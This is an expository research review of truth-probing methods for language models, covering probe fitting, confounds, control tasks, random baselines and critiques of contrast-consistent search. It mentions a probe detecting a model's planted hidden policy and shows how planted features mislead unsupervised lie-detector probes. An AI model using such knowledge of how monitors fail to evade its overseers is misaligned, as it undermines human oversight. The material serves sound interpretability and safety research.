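# Methodological confounds in truth-probing experiments on language models

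## What a truth probe measures and what can mislead it

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement or an answer is true. To build one, researchers run statements with known truth values through the model, record the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes each statement), and fit a classifier to them. The probe does not use the model's written answer. If it correctly classifies new statements, this suggests that the model carries information about their truth, possibly even where its output is false. Such information is called latent knowledge.

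Truth probes are appealing because a model's output is a poor guide to what it learned in training. For example, language-model assistants produce more falsehoods when the prompt includes the biography of a less educated user. Marks and Tegmark (2023) cite this finding in *The Geometry of Truth* to argue for techniques that go beyond the output. But a high probe score may not reveal latent knowledge, because the score depends on the classifier, the choice of statements, and any other properties that correlate with truth in those statements, as well as on the model.

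### Layers, token positions and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and it is the only input a probe receives.

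Token position matters because the activation at one token in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the activation over "Chicago" cannot contain any information from "Canada". The network can combine the two only towards the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark therefore probed the activation over the closing full stop, using layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B, one of Meta's open models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used the final token, at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe result is specific to the token position and layer that the researchers chose.

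### Fitting a probe

The commonest truth probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps large negative sums to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

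A difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean, needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the vector from the second to the first:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(true) = σ(θ·x)

If the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for how the activations spread around the two class averages. They replace θ·x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's average. This version is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis.

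Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and a second feature along another that is not at right angles to it. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, so its direction tilts away from the second feature's. The difference of means stays on the truth direction if the second feature varies independently of truth, but most problems arise when it doesn't.

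Researchers also use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries, and contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The extra flexibility of MLPs may help little in detecting truth. On medical exam questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a difference-of-means probe matched the study's own linear probe and that an MLP added no meaningful gain.

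### Accuracy, AUROC and the majority-class baseline

Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. This baseline is 50% on a balanced true/false dataset but can be much higher on an unbalanced one. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes on GPT-2 to tell whether two expressions in a sentence refer to the same thing. Their logistic-regression probe reached 81.21% accuracy, only 2.88 percentage points above the majority-class baseline of 78.33%.

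AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cutoff at 0.5, the same probe's accuracy is only 60%, because one true statement scores below the cutoff and one false statement scores above it. AUROC needs no cutoff, and a probe that gives every item the same score gets 0.5 however imbalanced the classes are. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. A probe with a high AUROC can still have a badly placed cutoff, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use it to accept or reject answers.

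### From decoding to knowing to using

Showing that a model knows the truth requires more evidence than showing that a probe decodes it, and showing that the model uses it requires still more.

Decoding requires the least evidence, only a score on held-out statements that clearly beats a suitable baseline. On its own, such a score can be almost uninformative. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In that sense, the truth of a sentence is also "in" the bare text, and the probe might do all the work of extracting it.

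To claim that a model knows whether a statement is true, researchers must show that the network itself computed the property the probe detects, and that this property is truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in the study of neural networks, lists confusing decodability with computation among its standard failure modes: researchers measure whether a property can be decoded, then make a claim about what the network computes. Even a probe that detects something the model computed may be detecting a property closely related to truth. Bao and colleagues concede that, because models learn by imitating human text, their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted human belief and objective fact. Testing a probe on statements where belief and fact agree cannot show which of the two it tracks.

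Use requires an intervention. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes the underlying problem as a disconnect: researchers train the model first and the probe afterwards, and nothing in the probe's score depends on whether the model's later layers ever read the information. It could be a leftover from earlier processing, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note. One remedy is amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction w from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it,

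h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov reports that the inventors of the technique, working on grammatical properties, found that a property could be highly decodable and yet cost the model little when they removed it. The test is lopsided, though. A large change is evidence of use, whereas no change proves little, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

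Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They also ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The prediction shifted when they swapped activations over the city name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, where the prediction forms. They placed their probes over the end of the statement and its full stop because of this result. Swapping a whole activation transfers all the information in it, so the experiment shows which positions and layers affect the prediction but not what information they contain. Marks and Tegmark then intervened along the probes' own directions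 and found that mass-mean directions influenced the output more than those from other techniques. Bao and colleagues ran no causal test and list this among their limitations.

Someone who wants a probe only as an alarm does not need to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model with a deliberately planted hidden policy, where a simple linear probe distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. An alarm must still respond to the right property, because it will eventually be applied to text unlike its training data.

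### Confounds

A confound is a property that correlates with truth in the data, so a probe can score well by detecting that property instead of truth. Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, and 450 of the true statements are short but only 50 of the false ones are. A classifier that uses only length, labeling short statements true and long ones false, gets 450 true and 450 false statements right, for an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90.

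Experimenters usually set some statements aside for testing as a precaution. If they randomly assign 800 statements to a training set and 200 to a test set, the length rule still scores about 90% on the test set, because random assignment preserves the 90% agreement in both sets. Repeating the split with other draws does not change this. Testing on randomly held-out statements can show whether a probe has memorised individual statements, but not whether it has found the property the experimenter intended.

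A test set in which length correlates differently with truth does reveal whether a probe relies on length. If 90% of the true statements are long and 90% of the false ones are short, the accuracy of a rule that labels short statements true drops to 10%, while a probe that tracks truth scores as well as before. A probe that fails only because the text is unfamiliar should score near 50%, and a score far below that is hard to explain unless the probe relies on something whose relation to truth has flipped. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses test sets of this kind, in which truth is negatively correlated with a suspected confound such as text likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the wording.

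It is natural to hope that a probe will prefer truth if the model represents truth clearly. The arithmetic of the difference of means shows why it may not. Write each activation as t·u + f·v, where t is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, f is +1 for short and −1 for long ones, and u and v are the perpendicular vectors along which the model represents truth and length. With 90% agreement, f averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 among the true statements and −0.8 among the false ones. The difference of means is therefore 2u + 1.6v, and a statement's score along it is

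2t|u|² + 1.6f|v|²

For the 100 statements where truth and length disagree, the larger term determines the probe's output. Even if the model represents truth without any noise, the probe will classify these statements by length once the size of length's effect, |v|, exceeds about 1.12 times the size of truth's effect, |u|.

Logistic regression would do better on these idealised data because the 100 exceptions count as errors until the weights shift towards truth. This advantage shrinks as activations get noisier and exceptions rarer. Without any exceptions, no fitting method can distinguish truth from the confound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines such a case, in which truth and the answer prescribed to the model coincide throughout the fitting data.

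A text-only baseline, which is a classifier that never sees the activations, would catch a crude confound such as sentence length. Other confounds exist only because of what the model has learned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a network might represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. In a list of statements like "The city of Beijing is in China", close association and truth nearly always go together.

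### Controls on the probe itself

Hewitt and Liang examined a different source of error. The probe might have learned the task by itself, using the activations for little more than identifying words. They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, with activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For their control task, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. Grammatical knowledge does not help with this task, so a probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

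| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same tagging accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang's control scores show that the large MLP could have reached its 97.3 mostly by memorising words. Shrinking it a hundredfold barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

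Control tasks are difficult to apply to truth probing. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that their application to whole sentences is less clear. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and reproduce it at test time. A statement in a truth dataset usually occurs only once, so random labels would leave any probe at chance on new statements, whatever its capacity. Li and colleagues also found that control accuracy varied with the underlying model, which it should not do if it measured the probe alone. Their logistic-regression probe scored 48.75% on a control task with trained GPT-2 and 35.76% after they reset GPT-2's weights at random.

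Resetting the weights to random values is a separate control that works for sentences. Bao and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B, recorded activations at layer 12 for a dataset about the classes that animals belong to, trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.52 for an MLP, 0.58 for the mass-mean probe and 0.50 for a linear support vector machine. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. They conclude that the truth direction comes from pretraining and that simple probes cannot create it. The gap covers nearly the full range from chance to perfect, but the result is for one topic and one layer, and the 0.58 could be noise or a slight effect of the wording.

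A probe can score above chance even on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a probe that did so when predicting the sentiment of film reviews from a randomly weighted BERT, an older language model. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Random weights still preserve information about the input words, and for some tasks that information is nearly enough. The baseline is therefore the probe's accuracy on the random network, which may be well above 50%.

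Control tasks and random weights help show what a probe can construct from activations that lack the property, but neither rules out a confound in the data. Suppose a linear probe on the animal statements detects only how strongly the names of an animal and a class are associated in text. It doesn't need to memorise labels, so a control task would not flag it. An untrained network lacks these associations, so the probe would score at chance with random weights and could score almost perfectly with trained ones. It would still classify "The dog is not a mammal" as true.

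## Contrast-consistent search compared with random and simpler probes

The probes described so far learn from labelled statements, so researchers can only train them on questions whose answers they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. A claim and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to follow that rule inside a model, so they searched for a direction in activation space that does. Later reanalyses agreed that CCS often finds accurate probes, but disputed how much of the accuracy comes from the search.

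### How CCS works

CCS starts from a list of yes/no questions without answers and a language model whose weights stay fixed. It turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For a film review, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". The researchers record the model's activation φ for each version, usually at the last token.

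Every x⁺ ends in "Yes" and every x⁻ in "No". A probe that detected only this word could give probability 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and it would follow the negation rule perfectly while ignoring truth. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two halves separately, subtracting from each activation the average of its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This removes the constant effect of the final word. It preserves the truth signal only if "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often, so Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

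A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). To choose θ and b, CCS minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, for confidence, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81. A low loss does not show that a probe tracks truth, because for any division of the questions into two groups, some probe has zero loss.

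Burns and colleagues ran the minimisation from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checked whether the result exceeded 0.5.

### Accuracy against zero-shot prompting

The experiments used six models that were current at the time and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, textual inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, except one that had 500, and about nine prompt wordings. 60% of the examples were used for training without labels and 40% for testing.

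Burns and colleagues mainly compared contrast-consistent search (CCS) with zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model assigns the higher probability. Because models often assign one answer a higher probability whatever the question, they calibrated this baseline by shifting its threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. They also trained a logistic regression with labels, as a ceiling, and tested a simpler unsupervised probe, the top principal component.

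| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

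The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4 points, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompt wordings. Burns and colleagues put the standard error at no more than about 0.8 points, but this covers only random variation in which questions they sampled. The choice of models affects the result more, since the advantage ranges from −2.2 points for RoBERTa to 12.7 for T5 and averages less than 2 points without T5.

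### The misleading-prompt experiment

Beating zero-shot prompting does not by itself show that a model holds knowledge missing from its output. To test for such knowledge, Burns and colleagues tried to make the model's output less accurate without changing its knowledge. They placed seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, including one answer that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should answer the next question wrongly even if it has the information to answer correctly.

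The prefix had a large effect only on UnifiedQA. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models' zero-shot accuracy changed by about 3 points or less, and GPT-J's rose.

In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that the models behaved in much the same way when the prefix contained correct answers instead, so it may have lowered accuracy simply by being odd text. They also found that UnifiedQA's most probable words after film reviews were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix. With it, the most probable words had little to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, which the prefix also contained. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. The prefix seems more likely to have disrupted the model's performance of the task than to have made it give false answers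 while still representing the true ones.

The result also depends on which part of the model is probed. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the answer. The robust CCS probes used the encoder's activations. On the decoder's activations, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that information about the right answer remained in one model's encoder after an odd prefix had degraded the output.

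A test on DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version trained only to fill in masked words. They left the input unmasked and placed the candidate label in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the final token should carry little information about the label. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this model.

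### Why 50% is the wrong baseline

CCS sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". A probe that gives 0.9 to the true half of every contrast pair and 0.1 to the false half has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose between the two, calculating accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, and noted that the evaluation uses labels even though the training doesn't.

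Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell, without labels, which of the two groups contains the true statements. If statements A and B are in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The group that contains the "and" statements is therefore the false one. This method requires a model that handles such compounds reliably, and Burns and colleagues did not use it in their evaluations. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) later used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

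Choosing the better sign afterwards takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it raises the chance baseline. Coin flips average 50% accuracy if the sign is fixed in advance. If the experimenter may reverse all the answers whenever the score is below 50%, the average for n balanced questions rises to roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√n. This is 54% for 100 questions and 52% for 400, the usual test set size in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

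Random directions in activation space can do much better than coin flips, because their errors are not independent. Consider the difference between the two normalised halves of a pair, d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). Whatever the halves have in common, such as the topic of the question, largely cancels out. Write the remainder as

d = y·m + e

where y is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", m is the truth direction, and e is everything else. A random direction w is almost never at exactly right angles to m. Its scores w·d therefore lean one way for the "yes" questions and the other way for the "no" questions, and the choice of sign turns either lean into a success. In the idealised case where e is normally distributed and spreads evenly over a large number of dimensions, the accuracy of a random direction on a large test set averages

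1/2 + arctan(r)/π

where r² is the variance due to truth divided by the variance due to everything else. If truth makes up 1% of the variance in the differences, random directions average 53%. At 10% they average 60%, and at 50% they average 75%. With the sign fixed beforehand the average is 50% in all three cases, since w and −w are equally likely.

### Random probes and orthogonal probes

The original CCS paper did not test random directions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested them on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using a modified version of the original code, in which Roger reports major bugs. The random directions were the probes CCS starts from, left untrained. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

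In a reply below the post, Burns agreed that random probes are the right baseline but disputed that CCS was only slightly better. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. This doubt is reasonable because Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, where the truth signal is strong. For the same reason, the 75% is not a valid baseline for the 71.2% average over all ten datasets, and it remains unknown how much training contributed to that average. The high accuracy of random probes does help explain why CCS sometimes works after training on a single contrast pair, as Burns and colleagues found.

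Random probes have since become a standard comparison. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, include one among the baselines in their Llama 3.1 experiments. They still choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, but they do this for both the random probe and CCS, so the comparison is fair even though both scores depend on labels.

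Roger also tested whether the CCS direction is unique. After finding one probe, Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 "truth-like" directions and that identifying the one that represents the model's beliefs could be hard.

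Many directions can classify statements accurately even when the data contain only one feature. In the discussion, Roger gave an example in which every true item is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate axis then classifies all items perfectly, even though the axes are at right angles to one another. Burns similarly explained that two well-separated clusters in a space of many dimensions can be divided by many different boundaries. It therefore matters whether the 20 probes disagree about particular statements, which cannot be determined from Roger's accuracy figures.

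A further experiment fits the single-feature account. Roger removed the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, and the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Commenters pointed out that simulated data unrelated to language models behave the same way, so the result is mostly due to geometry. The result still makes the CCS direction a poor choice for amnesic probing, because deleting that direction leaves most of the linearly available information about truth in place.

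Finally, Roger checked whether CCS probes satisfy the consistency condition on new questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every input has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test data, because they confidently rated both halves of a pair true, or both false. Their answers were still usually right, because the prediction averages the two halves and the correct half tended to have the more extreme score. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that one can always add the target questions to the training set because the method is unsupervised. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort questions, but accepting it means giving up the idea that logical consistency identifies the direction as truth.

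### How much the contrast pairs contribute

The top-principal-component results in the table above support the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues computed the difference d for every contrast pair and used the direction along which the differences vary most as a probe. Without the CCS loss, this probe averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS, and it did better than CCS on RoBERTa. On these datasets, nearly all of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and their normalisation, and the CCS loss adds about one point.

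The two methods are less different than they look. Since the normalised halves average to zero, the variance of the differences along a direction θ is

E[(θ·φ̃⁺)²] + E[(θ·φ̃⁻)²] − 2E[(θ·φ̃⁺)(θ·φ̃⁻)]

where φ̃⁺ and φ̃⁻ are short for φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻). The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when the two halves get opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. Looking for variance in the differences therefore rewards much the same things as the CCS loss.

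Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss separately by training probes with only one of them. They used activations over the answer from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, on five datasets where CCS works well. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
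|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term originally motivated the method, but it performs poorly alone. Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can satisfy it by choosing a direction in which the activations hardly vary. The probe then assigns about 0.5 to both statements in a contrast pair, so their probabilities add up to 1 regardless of which statement is true. The confidence term pushes the probe towards high-variance directions, and after the contrast pairs are normalised, one of those directions often corresponds to truth.

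The top principal component of the contrast-pair differences often classifies about as accurately as contrast-consistent search (CCS), but not always. When the probes read the closing full stop instead of the answer, the top component's accuracy dropped to 56% on number comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS had median accuracies of 92%, 98% and 93%. Truth was still easy to find in the differences, but in the second or fourth component. The CCS loss therefore adds almost nothing at the answer token, where Burns and colleagues usually probed, but it does help on some datasets one token later.

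At the full stop, it helps to measure consistency relative to the overall variance. Schouten and Bloem kept only the last term of the expression above, which rewards opposite scores, and this restored accuracy to 93%, 99% and 93% on the three datasets. A standard matrix calculation then finds the best direction without random starting points. CCS can depend heavily on its starting point. On one textual-inference dataset, its accuracy over the answer ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts.

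Another weakness of contrast pairs, which no choice of loss can repair, is that they isolate truth only if nothing else differs systematically between the two halves. COPA, one of the ten datasets in the original paper, asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on COPA. They found that the most contrast-consistent direction separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones. For the premise that a host served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" lay at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second-best direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The confound arose without anyone planting it, because the two options tended to differ in mood as well as in plausibility, and mood made the larger difference in the activations.

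### What datasets share

The finding that has held up best is that CCS probes generalise across datasets. If CCS had picked up a separate quirk in each dataset, such as mood in COPA, a single probe could not work on all of them. For each model, Roger trained one CCS probe on all the datasets the model could solve and found it not significantly less accurate than separate probes for each dataset. Burns and colleagues had found a similar result (71.5% for joint training against 71.2% for separate training). They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

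The transfer tests may be lenient in two ways. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of each test dataset separately, so the probe needs a batch of questions from the new task before it can classify any of them. And if the better sign is chosen anew for each test set, a direction that points towards truth in film reviews and away from it in news topics would count as a successful transfer. Neither seems enough to produce accuracies above 90% across several tasks with a single direction, so CCS does find something that these datasets share.

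Roger and Burns agree that this shared feature may not represent what the model believes is true. As with the probes of Bao and colleagues, it could equally represent what people commonly believe, which nearly always matches the correct answer on ordinary benchmarks like these.

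## Planted features that unsupervised probes mistake for knowledge

On ordinary benchmarks, the correct answer may be the most prominent feature that varies between contrast pairs. A method that finds prominent features of any kind would then appear to have found knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by adding other prominent features to the text. They also proved that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over any other way of dividing the questions.

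The planted features vary independently of the right answer, so unlike a confound, they cannot raise a probe's accuracy. A probe that detects one of them instead of truth scores about 50%, which makes the failure easy to see. Using such a feature doesn't help a probe fit labels, but CCS trains without labels, so nothing in its training data indicates which feature the probe should detect.

### Any binary feature can minimise the loss

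The CCS loss is low when the two probabilities in a contrast pair add up to 1 and at least one of them is near 0. Take any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q), and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The loss for each pair is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. No probe can do better, and the averaged prediction for each question is exactly h(q).

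The problem shows up with just two questions, whether cats are mammals and whether whales are. The answer to both is yes, but if h is 1 for animals that live in the sea and 0 for the rest, then h is 0 for cats and 1 for whales.

| Text | Truth probe | Sea-animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 1 |
| Are whales mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are whales mammals? No | 0 | 0 |

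Both probes have zero loss. The sea-animal probe outputs "yes" for whales and "no" for cats, and reversing its outputs would make it wrong about whales instead of cats.

A second theorem covers the intermediate probabilities that trained probes give. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers at the same loss, by replacing p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of each pair is 0.1 away from 1, and the most confident probability in each pair is 0.1 away from 0 or 1. The theorem requires a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Farquhar and colleagues also used this term in their experiments.

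These theorems concern functions of the questions and do not show which features a model represents, so they do not settle Burns and colleagues' claim that few features inside models behave like truth. A CCS probe is also linear, so it cannot express every function. This limits the probe little on the training data, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the questions when the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts. But an arbitrary division would not carry over to new questions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the model, the prompt and the optimiser all affect which probe training finds, so their case against CCS in practice depends on the experiments.

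### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. Besides CCS, they tested the top principal component of the contrast-pair differences (PCA below) and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the lowest-loss probe out of ten.

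The simplest test used film reviews from IMDb. A random half of the reviews had "Banana" added after the sentiment label, and the other half had "Shed". Both texts in a contrast pair received the same word.

Without the added words "Banana" and "Shed", all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, so probes trained on the same data could learn different features.

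The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the planted words. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected throughout, although some of its CCS probes also picked up the planted words.

The probes read the last token, which was the sentiment label in the ordinary prompts but the random word in the modified ones, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from reading a position where truth is less prominent. Prompts that all ended in the same word would have been a better control. But the change of position cannot explain why so many probes separated the two words perfectly.

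### A character's opinion

Because real data is unlikely to contain stray words like "banana", Farquhar and colleagues next planted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review came "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the text ended with "I think it is" and the label. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Stating her opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the experiments on T5-FLAN-XXL repeated it several times to get a clear effect.

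These probes need not represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score by checking whether the two sentiment words in the text match. The prompt also leaves the right answer unclear. If everyone copies Alice, and Alice thinks the review is positive, "I think it is positive" is arguably a true report by the speaker, even if the review is negative.

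Another experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt showed her answering three questions about the topics of texts. In one version she answered correctly, and in the other she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. A probe might answer these consistently wrong, so the researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other questions.

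On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. This failure is more worrying than scoring 50% everywhere, because someone who checked the probe only on the other topics would trust it. However, PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect with any method.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes stayed accurate on company texts and none came close to following Alice, while PCA reached 100%. The model's output did follow her, and its accuracy on these texts fell from 96% to 39%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 17%.

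This failed replication is better evidence for unsupervised probing than the misleading-prompt experiment of Burns and colleagues, because the output changed in the intended direction and the probe could still recover the right answer from the activations. The result does not show that the model was hiding what it knew, since the prompt asked what Alice would say and the output often predicted her answer well. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Alice's opinion is more prominent in Chinchilla because that model is much larger. Since Mistral could apply her rule, it must have represented the rule somewhere, but apparently not prominently at the layer they probed.

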